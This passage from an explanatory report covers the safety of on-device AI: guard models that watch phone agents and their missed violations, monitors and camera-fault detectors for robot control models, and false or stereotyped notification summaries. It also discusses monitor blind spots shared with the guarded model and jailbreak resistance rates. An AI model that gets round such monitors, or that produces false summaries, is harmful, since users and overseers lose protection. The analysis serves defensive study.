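| MobileGrail, 4-bit with short reasoning | 71.4% | 19.0% | 6.6% | 14.3% | 4.7 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a server | 95.5% | 3.4% | 13.4% | 7.6% | 5.1 s |

A violation counts as intercepted only if the guard both labels the final action unsafe and blocks it, so the first two columns do not add up to 100 percent.

Training made the guard far more selective, but it still let through about one violation in five and blocked about one harmless task in seven. It also adds 4.7 seconds to every action on a high-end phone chip, so a task with 20 actions would take about a minute and a half longer. The guard used 3.67 GiB of memory, nearly half of an 8 GB phone's total. A 1.6-billion-parameter version needed only 1.10 GiB but took 5.6 seconds per action, and it intercepted about 59 percent of violations at full precision.

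In a live test, the most accurate version of the guard monitored an agent during 110 tasks that contained attacks. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, while completed tasks rose from 48 to 58, because the guard explained each block and the agent could continue with the user's task. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because an attack that the guard interrupts halfway counts as partial. The agent had 27 billion parameters, too many for a phone, and running the guard on the device keeps screens private only if the agent runs there too.

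### When the model and its guard fail together

Adding a guard lowers the failure rate, but by how much depends on whether the guard catches the model's particular mistakes:

combined failure rate = model's failure rate × share of those failures that the guard misses

Suppose a model complies with 10 percent of harmful requests, and its guard misses 20 percent of harmful requests overall. For 1,000 harmful requests:

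| How their errors are related | Requests the model complies with | Of these, missed by the guard | Combined failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 20 | 2% |
| Some shared blind spots | 100 | 60 | 6% |
| Guard misses everything that fools the model | 100 | 100 | 10% |

The guard's overall miss rate is 20 percent in every row, but in the last row it adds no protection. The guard and the model are likely to fail on the same inputs if they come from the same family, learned from similar data, or both handle a language poorly. The guard is usually quantized too, and rounding can make it less accurate, just as it can weaken a model's refusals.

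SafeShield's results show how hard it is to detect shared blind spots. Without its input and output checks, the system complied with 16.5 percent of 400 harmful requests. The output check alone reduced this to 6.75 percent, and the input check alone reduced it to 0.25 percent, which is one request. With both checks, the system still complied with one request. If the checks failed independently, the expected number would be about 0.4, so a single failure is consistent with both independence and a shared blind spot.

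A maker should test the guard on requests that the model is known to get wrong, to measure how often both fail on the same request. If the model fails on 10 percent of harmful requests, the maker needs to try about 1,000 of them to find 100 failures.

False alarms combine differently, since any one check can block a harmless request. Two checks that wrongly block 5 and 10 percent of harmless requests together block 14.5 percent if their errors are independent, but only 10 percent if the second blocks everything the first does. So a guard that differs from the model may annoy more users, even though it catches more of the model's failures.

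### Asking the user to confirm

An app can show the user a proposed action and wait for approval. This uses almost no memory, and the user can catch an agent's mistakes even if the guard misses the same ones. It does not stop a user who wants the harmful result.

Too many requests for confirmation can make users careless. Suppose 1 agent task in 1,000 contains a violation, and the app asks the user whenever the most accurate version of MobileGrail would block an action. That version intercepts 76.2 percent of violations but also blocks 15.7 percent of harmless tasks, so only about 1 in 200 requests would involve a real violation. A user who has approved so many harmless actions will probably approve the violation too. CORA makes fewer requests by asking the user about only some of the rejected actions. It stops others or has the agent reconsider them.

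The assistant cannot rely on the apps it operates to show a confirmation screen. Zhang and colleagues give an example from the file-storage app Dropbox, where tapping "Delete link" opens a confirmation screen but tapping "Share" shares the file at once. The assistant therefore needs its own confirmation step before any action that might be final. When the action is a payment, ordinary code should fill in the amount and recipient on the confirmation screen from the actual transaction, because a model that has misinterpreted the payment may also describe it wrongly.

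### Handing a request to a server or a person

If the device doesn't answer a request, it can pass it to a larger model on a server. In the threshold example, the phone answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 42 wrong. If a server model gets 5 percent of the other 400 wrong, it adds 20 mistakes, and the overall error rate falls from 20 to 6.2 percent. However, 40 percent of the questions leave the phone.

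The share of requests sent to a server may have to be much higher if users expect the quality of a large model. In the work the survey describes, small models matched large ones on the 20 percent of requests where they were most confident. A phone that answered only those would send the other 80 percent to a server. *Routing Without Training* lets the developer choose the share. A lower share limits cost or exposure but leaves more mistakes on the phone.

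*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets the threshold by limiting only the local model's errors on questions that the server would have answered correctly. This target is sensible because sending a question to a server that would also get it wrong exposes the user's data for nothing. But the local model in that test had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to phones.

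The requests that leave the device may be the most sensitive. Small models contain the least information about rare topics, so a phone might answer a question about headaches itself but send one about a rare inherited disease to a server. Earlier messages may have to go too, if the question depends on them. Servers designed to keep no user data, such as Apple's, reduce the exposure, but the data still leaves the phone. An app can ask before each hand-off or let the user disable them, though asking often would encourage careless approval.

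Hand-off also fails when there is no connection, and working offline is one of the main reasons to run a model on the device. In the example, an offline user would get no answer to 400 of the 1,000 questions. The app could show the uncertain answers with a warning, but at this threshold 158 of those 400 would be wrong.

Handing requests to a person is practical for only a few kinds of request. If 10 million people each make 20 requests a day, and 1 percent of those go to a person who spends a minute on each, the service needs over 33,000 hours of work a day. A maker can afford to have people handle emergencies or disputed payments, but most other requests will have to stay on the device or go to a server.

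## Robots controlled by on-board models

Many new robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Unlike a phone assistant, a robot that adjusts its arm 20 times a second cannot wait for a guard model or the user to approve each action, so a wrong output can make it hit or drop something before anyone reacts.

### From camera image to movement

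Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested two of these models with one camera overlooking the scene and another on the robot's wrist. The model and the robot repeat four steps:

1. The model receives the instruction, the latest image from each camera and, in most of the tests, the robot's own measurements of its position and grip, known as proprioception.
2. Starting from random numbers, it works out a short sequence of movements in several passes. Each movement consists of seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.
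3. The robot carries out the first few movements, one every twentieth of a second.
4. The model looks at new images and plans again, and the robot drops the rest of the old plan.

Physical Intelligence's π0.5 plans ten movements at a time and the robot carries out five of them, so the model gets a new view of the scene every quarter of a second. NVIDIA's GR00T plans 40 movements, and the robot carries out eight of them in 0.4 seconds. Both models are small, with 3.6 billion and about 3 billion parameters.

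Developers train robot-control models largely on recordings of people operating robots. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, lists compounding errors among the main obstacles to using these models. If a small error takes a robot's arm somewhere the recordings never covered, the next movement is more likely to be wrong too.

The short planning cycle is the main reason to run the model on the robot. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 takes 77 milliseconds to produce a plan on a fast desktop graphics card. A server with a good connection could still return a plan within the quarter of a second available. But if the connection stalls, the ten planned movements run out after half a second, and the arm has to stop or continue without new camera images.

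Controlling robots from a server can work where the network is good and staff are nearby. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that shared a model in the cloud. After training, their success rates on five tasks ranged from 93.3 to 99.2 percent, with 120 trials per task. With all 96 running, the fleet had a local fault every 22 minutes on average, or about one every 35 hours per robot. Operators were there to reset the scene, but a robot in a home or on a remote site may have nobody nearby to do this.

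Many humanoid robots use two models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). A reasoning model plans the task, and a vision-language-action model turns the plan into movements. The reasoning model can be slower, so a developer may run it on a server.

### Gemini Robotics On-Device 2

Google DeepMind's model for running on the robot itself is available only to selected testers. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), gives success rates on two robots that the model first met in additional training. The rates rose with the hours of training per task:

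| Robot | On-Device 1, least to most training | On-Device 2, least to most training |
|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 0.0% to 6.7% | 6.7% to 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% to 33.3% | 24.4% to 75.6% |

The new version is much better than the old one, but it still failed almost half the time on the SO101 and a quarter of the time on the Dexmate. The card does not give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of 1/45, so 45 trials per figure is a plausible guess. If so, the true success rates could be anywhere from about 39 to 67 percent for the SO101 and 61 to 86 percent for the Dexmate.

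Google DeepMind tested the model mainly on standing robots with two arms, and its model card excludes the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control. The company also warns that the model has trouble with unfamiliar tasks and with robots that have many joints. Its safety tests tracked collision rates, but the card doesn't include them.

The card recommends three further layers of protection. The card for the first version, Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025), already recommended a reasoning model and low-level controllers. The new card adds balance control and separate safety mechanisms in the hardware. A developer whose robot works offline has to fit all of this on the machine:

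| Layer | What it does | What the developer must supply offline |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | Judges whether a task is sensible and safe | A model that fits on the robot, or a fixed list of permitted tasks |
| Low-level controllers | Avoid collisions, keep balance and limit force | Controllers tuned to that robot's joints and tools |
| Hardware protection | Stops or limits the machine when the rest fails | An emergency stop and limits that work without the model |

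The reasoning layer is the hardest to replace. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak test contains hundreds of harmful requests to robots, disguised as ordinary requests. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of them and the reasoning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82 percent. Neither score applies to On-Device 2, which outputs only movements and so cannot refuse in words or ask what the user meant.

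A reasoning model's timing is also too imprecise for an emergency stop. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3 percent accuracy at finding the right moment in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at 250 mm per second, the limit for the weakest class of industrial robot, travels 24 cm in that time.

The developer also has to decide what the robot does when a camera or controller fails, and test the whole system on the actual machine. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that the company has not tested its models on every make of robot and that customers are responsible for using them safely. The models should stop work when a person comes close, but the company says this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system."

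### What a 96 percent success rate means for safety

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a 96 percent success rate for Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line required. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands while a reasoning model tracked the job. 凤凰网 notes that the company did not disclose how many trials it ran or how long they lasted. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could be from 80 to 99 percent.

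The task was also narrow. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists results for the earlier Gemini Robotics 2 that range from 92 percent for unscrewing a light bulb to 32 percent for using a dustpan, with 36 percent for screwing a bulb in.

Suppose a robot with 96 percent success makes one pick a minute. It fails 2.4 times an hour. Most failures are harmless, such as a bracket that slips back into the bin. To find out how many may be dangerous, take the limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, the highest rate that performance level d allows for a safety function:

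dangerous failures per hour = picks per hour × failure rate × share of failures that are dangerous

With 60 picks an hour and a failure rate of 0.04, the share must stay below 1 in 2.4 million. A better model helps, but much less than one might hope:

| Success rate | Failed picks per hour | Largest share that may be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 75.6% | 14.6 | 1 in 14.6 million |
| 96% | 2.4 | 1 in 2.4 million |
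| 99.2% | 0.48 | 1 in 480,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 1 in 60,000 |

Developers cannot show by testing that only 1 in 2.4 million failed picks is dangerous, because the robot would have to work for about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. The calculation also understates the risk, because it leaves out successful picks in which the arm hits someone.

### What protective functions can and cannot do

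A protective function is a separate, simple mechanism, such as a force limit or emergency stop, that keeps a machine safe when its main controller fails. Suppose a robot's model fails 2.4 picks per hour, and 1 failed pick in 1,000 would injure a nearby worker without a protective function. The model would then create a dangerous situation about every 417 hours, which is 2,400 times as often as a limit of one per million hours allows.

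If the arm also has a force limit that breaks down once per million hours, it cannot push hard enough to injure anyone while the limit works. If the limit breaks unnoticed, the next dangerous pick causes an injury, on average 417 hours later, and the owner then repairs the robot. Each breakdown therefore leads to at most about one injury, so injuries happen at most about once per million hours, even if the model gets much worse.

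Regular checks of the force limit reduce the risk further. If a daily self-test catches every breakdown, a broken limit stays in use for 12 hours on average. The chance of a dangerous pick in that time is about 3 percent, so injuries fall to roughly one per 35 million hours.

A protective function only guards against the model's errors if it does not depend on the model or on the same inputs. If the model and the check for nearby people share a camera, and its image freezes while the floor is empty, neither will detect a person who then walks in. Force limits must also suit the body part at risk and the tool the robot is holding, since a force that is harmless to a forearm can injure an eye, and a gentle push is enough to drive a knife into a hand.

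Some mistakes involve no unusual force or speed. A robot may hand a patient the wrong medicine while moving slowly, staying in its permitted area and letting go at the right moment. A force limit also does not prevent a robot from leaving a pan on a lit stove.

These hazards need a check on the task itself. Suppose a robot hands over one medicine an hour and picks the wrong one 4 percent of the time, or about once a day. Ordinary code could compare the barcode on the package with the prescription and keep the gripper closed unless they match. If that check misses 1 wrong package in 10,000, a patient receives the wrong medicine once per 250,000 hours. The check works because it does not rely on the model to recognize the package. Most household tasks have no equivalent of the barcode, which is a good reason to keep medicines and stoves off the list of permitted tasks.

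### When a camera goes black or freezes

A vision-language-action model depends on its cameras, but a hand can cover a lens, or a stalled data link can leave the model with an old image. Suh and colleagues compared these two faults for π0.5 and GR00T in a simulator by blacking out or freezing one camera's image while the other camera kept working.

The results below are for π0.5 with proprioception and a fault present from the start of the task. Each row covers 150 attempts. "Sustained high force" means a recorded contact force above 100 newtons for at least a quarter of a second. The 100-newton threshold is twice the pushing force allowed for the weakest class of industrial robot.

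| Camera fault | Task success | Sustained high force | Moved another object by over 2 cm | Exceeded a joint's speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 1.3% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 36.7% | 39.3% | 85.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% | 36.0% | 42.7% | 38.0% |

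Both wrist-camera faults made the robot fail most or all attempts, with success rates of 21.3 and 0 percent. These rates do not show how the faults differed in safety. The robot pressed hard on something in 36 percent of attempts with the frozen image and in none with the black one. GR00T was also less safe with the frozen image. When the fault was present from the start, it exceeded a joint's speed limit in 82.0 percent of attempts with the frozen image and 3.3 percent with the black one.

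A frozen image is probably worse because it still looks valid. It keeps showing the gripper some distance from the object, so the model keeps issuing commands to move closer. With a frozen wrist camera, the commands stayed almost identical to normal ones for the first 20 steps, or one second, but had almost nothing in common with them between 2.5 and 4 seconds.

Ordinary software has time to act during that first second. A program can check whether each image has a new time stamp, or whether several images in a row are identical, which almost never happens with a working camera. At 20 images a second, it could detect a freeze within about a fifth of a second, well before the commands drift. A stalled camera can keep sending an old picture with new time stamps, so a developer should check both the time stamps and the images.

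The timing of a camera failure also matters. When the wrist camera froze only after the gripper had closed on the object, π0.5 still finished 69.3 percent of tasks, and sustained high force occurred in 2.0 percent. The robot dropped the object in 4.0 percent of attempts when the image went black at that point and 2.0 percent when it froze, though that is only six drops against three. Drops were much more common without proprioception. With a black wrist camera, π0.5 then dropped the object in 28.7 percent of attempts and GR00T in 42.7 percent.

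#### The test on a real robot

Suh and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with π0.5 on a WidowX robot arm that had to put a block in a bowl. Each condition had ten trials:

- **No fault:** 10 successes
- **Scene camera black:** 9 successes
- **Scene camera frozen:** 5 successes
- **Wrist camera black or frozen:** no successes in either case

Trials on the real arm confirmed that the wrist camera matters most and that a frozen image from the scene camera is worse than a black one. In two of the nine successful trials with a black scene camera, the arm touched something it should not have, which never happened in trials without a fault. In the simulator, frozen images also pushed the joints closer to their limits, but the real trials did not consistently reproduce this. Ten trials are far too few to estimate how often a real arm would use dangerous force.

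#### Two partial remedies

One remedy is to train the model to handle camera faults. Suh and colleagues retrained π0.5 with one camera's image blacked out in 20 percent of the examples. Its success rate with a black scene camera rose to about 95 percent. Success also rose with frozen images, which were not in the training, from 2.7 to 53.0 percent for the scene camera and from 0 to 30.0 percent for the wrist camera. They also trained a version without proprioception to handle wrist-camera faults. With a frozen wrist camera, this training increased unwanted contact from 5.9 to 10.0 percent of time steps, although it made joint speeds safer.

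The other remedy needs no retraining. Inside the model, the robot's software replaces the faulty camera's input with an average computed from normal training images. For frozen cameras, this reduced unwanted contact, disturbance of other objects and excessive speed in π0.5. For a black scene camera, it raised the success rate from 22.7 to 64.7 percent, but the share of attempts in which the robot disturbed other objects also rose, from 6.7 to 13.3 percent. Suh and colleagues suggest that a black image makes the robot move less, while the average leads it to carry on even though it still cannot see.

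A developer who measured only task success would adopt both remedies without noticing the extra contact. For a robot near people, stopping when a camera fails is usually better than finishing the task.

### Detecting failures as they happen

A program that monitors for camera faults will miss errors the model makes when the camera image is clear. Seligmann and colleagues built VLA-FAIL to detect such errors. It raises an alarm if either of two scores is too high.

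The first score measures how unusual the situation is for the model. Just before it outputs a movement, its last layer holds a list of numbers, f. The developer runs the model over its training data once and records the average of these numbers, μ, and how they vary together, Σ. While the robot works, the detector computes:

distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

For a single number, this is the squared deviation from the average divided by the usual squared deviation. If the number averages 5 and typically varies by 1, a value of 8 scores 9.

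The second score measures whether the model keeps changing its plan. Each new plan overlaps with the unused part of the previous one. Suppose the old plan would have moved the gripper to 10, 11 and 12 cm. If the new plan gives 10.1, 11.1 and 12.1 cm, the average difference is 0.1 cm. The detector divides this by the 2 cm the new plan covers, which gives a score of 0.05. If the new plan turns back to 9, 8 and 7 cm, the score is 1.5. Even a good model sometimes changes its plan, so the detector averages the score over time and reacts only if the plans keep differing.

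The model already computes most of the numbers used in both scores, so the detector added only 1 to 3 milliseconds per plan. Seligmann and colleagues set the alarm thresholds using 20 successful runs per task and tested the detector on real robots controlled by π0.5 and a smaller model, X-VLA. The paper gives the same results for both models on the Cups task, probably by mistake, so the table leaves it out.

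| Task | X-VLA: failures detected | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: failures detected | π0.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that the detector flagged as failures, and some tasks had very few successful runs. Mixer's 17 percent is probably one run in six. The detection rates are more reliable and range from a third of failures to all of them. A developer therefore has to measure the detector's performance on each task and model.

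One of the better results is a detector that catches 96 percent of failures with a 7 percent false alarm rate. The robot that makes one pick a minute fails 40 times in 1,000 picks, and this detector would catch about 38 of those failures. It would also give about 67 false alarms, so only 36 percent of alarms would be real, and someone would have to respond to about six alarms an hour. Unnoticed failures would fall from 2.4 an hour to about one every ten hours, which is valuable for productivity but still far more than one per million hours. An alarm can also come after the arm has already hit something.

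The VLA-FAIL detector can miss failures in which the model acts smoothly and consistently, for example when it ignores the instruction or stops halfway. It would probably also miss a robot smoothly handing over the wrong medicine. Seligmann and colleagues state that the detector has no formal safety guarantee and should not be the only protection around people.

#### Detectors that keep learning

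A detector can also become outdated. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) replayed 434 recorded runs of four vision-language-action models on real SO-101 arms. They measured how often a detector gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful run of the same task, where guessing would give 50 percent. A detector trained on one task scored 62 percent on that task, but 54 percent after the robot switched to a new task with a new version of the model.

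The detector learns from the result of every run by recalculating only the last layer of its network, which takes little computation. After a switch, it scored 66 percent on average. It was no better than the fixed detector in the first ten runs, but in runs 21 to 30 it reached 71 percent, compared with 51 percent for the fixed detector. It therefore needs a few dozen results, including failures, before it helps.

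The alarm threshold also adjusts itself, but only after successful runs, since only those can produce a false alarm. With a target of 10 percent, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so the changes balance when one successful run in ten sets off an alarm. In simulation, false alarms stayed at 8 to 9 percent overall, but rose to between 19 and 37 percent when the lighting and the objects changed together. On the longest simulated tasks, the detector gave an early alarm in 48 percent of failing runs, compared with 39 percent for the version that does not adjust.

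The method suits an on-board computer because it took about 2 milliseconds per plan on one core of a small Jetson board and stored 1 MB. However, Jadhav and colleagues had not yet run it live on a robot, and they had too few real recordings to measure false alarms. When nothing changed, learning made the detector worse on the original task, at 56 percent instead of 62. The method also requires feedback after each run on whether the robot succeeded. A scale or a later inspection can supply this in a factory, but in a home the owner would have to supply it.

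### When stopping is dangerous

For a robot arm bolted to the floor, stopping is usually the safest response to an alarm, because brakes hold the joints in place. But a stopped arm can keep a person pinned against a table, so rescuers need a way to move it by hand.

A walking robot needs power and working balance control to stay upright. If an emergency stop cuts the power to its motors, it falls. If a robot 1.7 meters tall topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the ground at about 7 meters per second, 28 times the speed limit for the weakest class of industrial arm. A person who pressed the stop button because the robot came too close may be standing where it lands.

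It is safer for a robot to get low before switching off, because it then has less distance to fall. In September 2026, Agility Robotics launched a humanoid designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the robot dropping to its knees when a person comes around a corner.

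But a robot has to balance while it kneels, so the protective function depends on sensors, motors and control software that must keep working for a second or more after the fault. That is much harder to guarantee than cutting the power. The robot also needs different responses for different situations, because kneeling on stairs or while carrying a pot of boiling water could injure someone. False alarms are also more of a problem, because each one interrupts the work and wears the machine.

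### The record of injuries

No public source appears to document an injury in 2025 or 2026 that investigators traced to a vision-language-action model. The available reports are mostly videos and news stories. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Chinese robot that ran into a wall while training for a competition in August, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. The article doesn't identify the software that controlled the robot. *הוול סטריט ג'ורנל* (לוי, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report in which experts warned about heavy humanoids falling on people and the lack of clear standards, after several incidents spread online.

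Incidents involving conventional robots are better documented. Suh and colleagues cite an analysis of 303 incidents between people and robots that attributed more than 60 percent to unexpected activation. They also cite a review of severe injuries reported to OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, that included finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* summarizes one OSHA case from 2019. A worker who was troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed its interlocked door, and the robot arm struck the worker, rupturing their intestines. An interlock normally stops a machine while its door is open, so closing the door from inside may have removed that protection.

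A lack of reported injuries is weak evidence that the new robots are safe. Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026) notes that most humanoids work in confined industrial spaces, where few people come near them. But HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, citing Counterpoint Research, reports that much of the recent growth in shipments has been in shops, theme parks and other public places. It puts total shipments in the first three quarters of 2026 at over 38,000.

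Nobody outside the companies knows how many of these robots run a vision-language-action model, or for how many hours. If 1,000 of them had each worked 2,000 hours near people without injuring anyone, the injury rate could still be as high as 1.5 per million hours by the rule of three. This estimate assumes that someone would have reported every injury.

Accident reports also tend to describe the machine and the injury but not the software. To tell a model error from a brake failure, an investigator would need the model's version, the last camera images, the movement commands it sent and a record of whether a protective function responded. On a robot that works offline, this evidence exists only if the developer chose to store it on the machine.

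## What has happened on phones, watches and sensors

Phones have a longer public record than robots, largely because one feature's mistakes appeared on lock screens under the names of well-known news organizations. That feature, Apple's notification summaries, condenses several notifications into a line or two. Apple released it in October 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. A model with about 3 billion parameters writes the summaries on the phone.

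Apple had measured how often the summaries failed. According to its 2024 technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, trained graders rated each summary as good, neutral or poor on readability, completeness, faithfulness to the original, format and harmfulness. A summary rated poor on any one of these counted as poor overall. The graders judged 74.9 percent of notification summaries good and 10.0 percent poor. They judged 15.9 percent of text message summaries poor.

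Apple (2024) evaluated 750 summaries of each kind, so the true rate of poor notification summaries was probably between 8 and 12 percent. That rate includes both clumsy and false summaries, and Apple did not publish the share that were false or a separate rate for news. It acknowledged that summaries sometimes lose important nuance.

### False headlines

The first false news summary to attract attention appeared within weeks. The New York Times had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the phone shortened this to "Netanyahu arrested." Pearl (2026), in *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*, credits Ken Schwencke, an editor at the investigative news site ProPublica, with spotting the problem. Others followed:

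| Date | False text on the phone | News organization named | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 21, 2024 | Netanyahu arrested | New York Times | Schwencke, with a screenshot on the social network Bluesky |
| December 2024 | Murder suspect Luigi Mangione shot himself | BBC | The BBC, which complained to Apple |
| January 3, 2025 | Luke Littler won a darts final that had not yet taken place | BBC | The BBC |
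| January 3, 2025 | Tennis player Rafael Nadal came out as gay | BBC | The BBC |
| Mid-January 2025 | Pete Hegseth fired | Washington Post | The Post's technology columnist, on Bluesky |

The Nadal summary came from a story about a different player, a Brazilian, according to MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines*. The BBC noted that the Mangione notification also contained two accurate items, about Syria and South Korea. A reader who knew those two were right had even less reason to doubt the false third item.

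Apple was slow to act. In December, it declined to comment on the BBC's complaint. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called for a halt to the feature that month, according to Silicon Republic's *Reporters Without Borders calls for halt to Apple Intelligence news feature* (2024). In January, Apple promised only an update that would make it clearer when AI had written the text. Until then, the only sign was a small icon showing an arrow and two lines of text, according to Heise's *Confusing AI summaries*.

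Eight weeks after Schwencke's post, and after the errors with the Washington Post's headlines, Apple turned off the summaries for news and entertainment apps. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that the same update also added a warning in the settings that summaries could contain errors, and put summaries from other apps in italics. Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline (BBC, *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*), which, like any limit of zero, amounted in practice to a permanent ban.

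Summaries of personal messages stayed on, although they had failed too. Heise describes a summary that turned a message about a difficult hike into a report of a suicide. Such a mistake can frighten a family, but personal messages have no publisher to complain about errors.

### The return of news summaries

News summaries came back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and reached all users that September. This time the phone asked users which notifications to summarize, with separate choices for news and entertainment, communication and social apps, and everything else. A red notice, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*, warned that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines." 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* reports that Apple also added a permanent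 line reading "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" and a one-time prompt to keep the summaries or turn them off for that app.

The new line telling people that Apple, rather than the BBC, wrote the text protects publishers more than readers, who still have to open the article to find out whether the summary is true. The BBC asked Apple not to bring the feature back, according to Heise's *AI summaries reactivated*. Heise also points out that even a better model would have only the short notification to summarize, because the phone cannot open the article for the missing details. One summary from the test version combined five news items and ended with the phrase "smell and age intelligence."

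Apple also improved the model, and the limited evidence suggests that this helped. In 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*, the writer recalls about one inaccurate summary a week under iOS 18 and none since the feature returned. A month after the release, the writer had also found no reports of new controversies. If the rate had still been one inaccurate summary a week, the chance of seeing none in a month would have been about 2 percent. The summaries on that phone therefore probably did improve, unless the writer had started checking less carefully.

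The next public complaint was about made-up words. In May 2026, a Reddit user posted a weather summary that began "Imbixtent light rain for the hour," and said they had seen the word three times. kltechs' *Is Apple Intelligence Making Up Words Now?* (2026), a repost of a news article, adds examples from two commenters, including "flemulating" and "stricively." One of them guessed that the model blends words when it can't find a shorter phrase, which is plausible because a model can join tokens that don't belong together.

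Three people are not enough to estimate how common invented words are. An invented word does less harm than a false headline because the reader can see at once that something is wrong. A spell checker on the phone could catch most invented words using very little memory, although it would have to allow names and slang.

In August 2026, Pearl reported that the red warning was still in place and that Apple was negotiating with publishers to supply news to its assistant, Siri.

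#### How much the public saw

Journalists saw the false headlines in their own notifications or heard about them from readers. Apple had a better source, since users can report a bad summary from their phones. The BBC noted, however, that Apple had not disclosed how many reports it had received. Apple says that it evaluates these reports and may train models on them, and that its customer support staff cannot see them.

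The published examples are probably a tiny fraction of the total. If 10 million people each received one inaccurate summary a week, the rate the 9to5Mac writer remembered, they would have received 110 million in the eleven weeks between release and suspension. The press covered about ten. Most would have been trivial, but nobody outside Apple can tell how many were not.

Apple's announcement of its 2026 models gives no error rate for summaries either.

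### An audit with invented texts

The nonprofit AI Forensics tested Apple's model more systematically, using texts it wrote itself. Its *On-Device Foundational Biases* (February 2026) examines whether the model treats groups of people differently. The auditors accessed the model through Apple's interface for app developers. The table combines their figures with details from The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*.

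| Texts | What the auditors checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 invented news stories, each in four versions that differed only in the main person's ethnicity | Whether the summary kept the ethnicity | Kept for 53% of White, 64% of Black, 86% of Hispanic and 89% of Asian people |
| Over 70,000 job scenarios with two people and an ambiguous "he" or "she" | Whether the summary tied the pronoun to one person | It did in 77%, and 67% of those choices matched a gender stereotype |
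| 900 ambiguous social scenarios | Whether the summary invented an association | It did in 15%, and 72% of those matched a stereotype |
| 200 real BBC headlines | Whether the summary kept first names | Kept for 80% of women and 69% of men |

The auditors had the model summarize every version of each news story ten times, for 8,000 summaries in all.

The four results differ in seriousness. A summary that keeps the word "Hispanic" is accurate, and the problem appears only when it is compared with the summaries that drop "White." In the social scenarios, the summaries contained false or unsupported statements about a particular person. One text mentioned two clients, one of them gay, and a positive medical test without specifying whose it was, and the summary attributed the test to the gay client. Another text said that one of two panelists did not know the topic, without specifying which, and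 the summary attributed this to the panelist of short stature.

The model invented an association in 15 percent of the 900 social scenarios, or about 135, and about 97 of those followed a stereotype. The auditors gave the same scenarios to Google's Gemma3-1B, which has a third as many parameters. It invented an association in 6 percent, or about 54, and 59 percent of those followed a stereotype. The gap in how often the two models invented associations is much too large to be chance, and it fits the evidence that a maker's training choices can matter more than a model's size. But if Gemma wrote longer summaries, that could explain part of the difference, because a longer summary has more room to keep both people in it.

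#### The objection that the texts were synthetic

AppleInsider says the biggest flaw in the research is that the auditors deliberately wrote ambiguous texts. AI Forensics states that its scenarios are "not naturalistic notifications." Real messages usually come with context. For example, someone who writes that the surgeon called the nurse because she was late may have mentioned earlier who was late.

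The objection is a strong reason not to treat the 15 percent as a rate for everyday use. The everyday rate could be far lower, because few notifications mention two people and leave unclear which one did something. The objection matters much less for the comparisons. The four versions of each news story were identical except for ethnicity, so the wording cannot explain why the summaries kept one ethnicity more often than another. Both models also received the same social scenarios, and the test of first names used real headlines.

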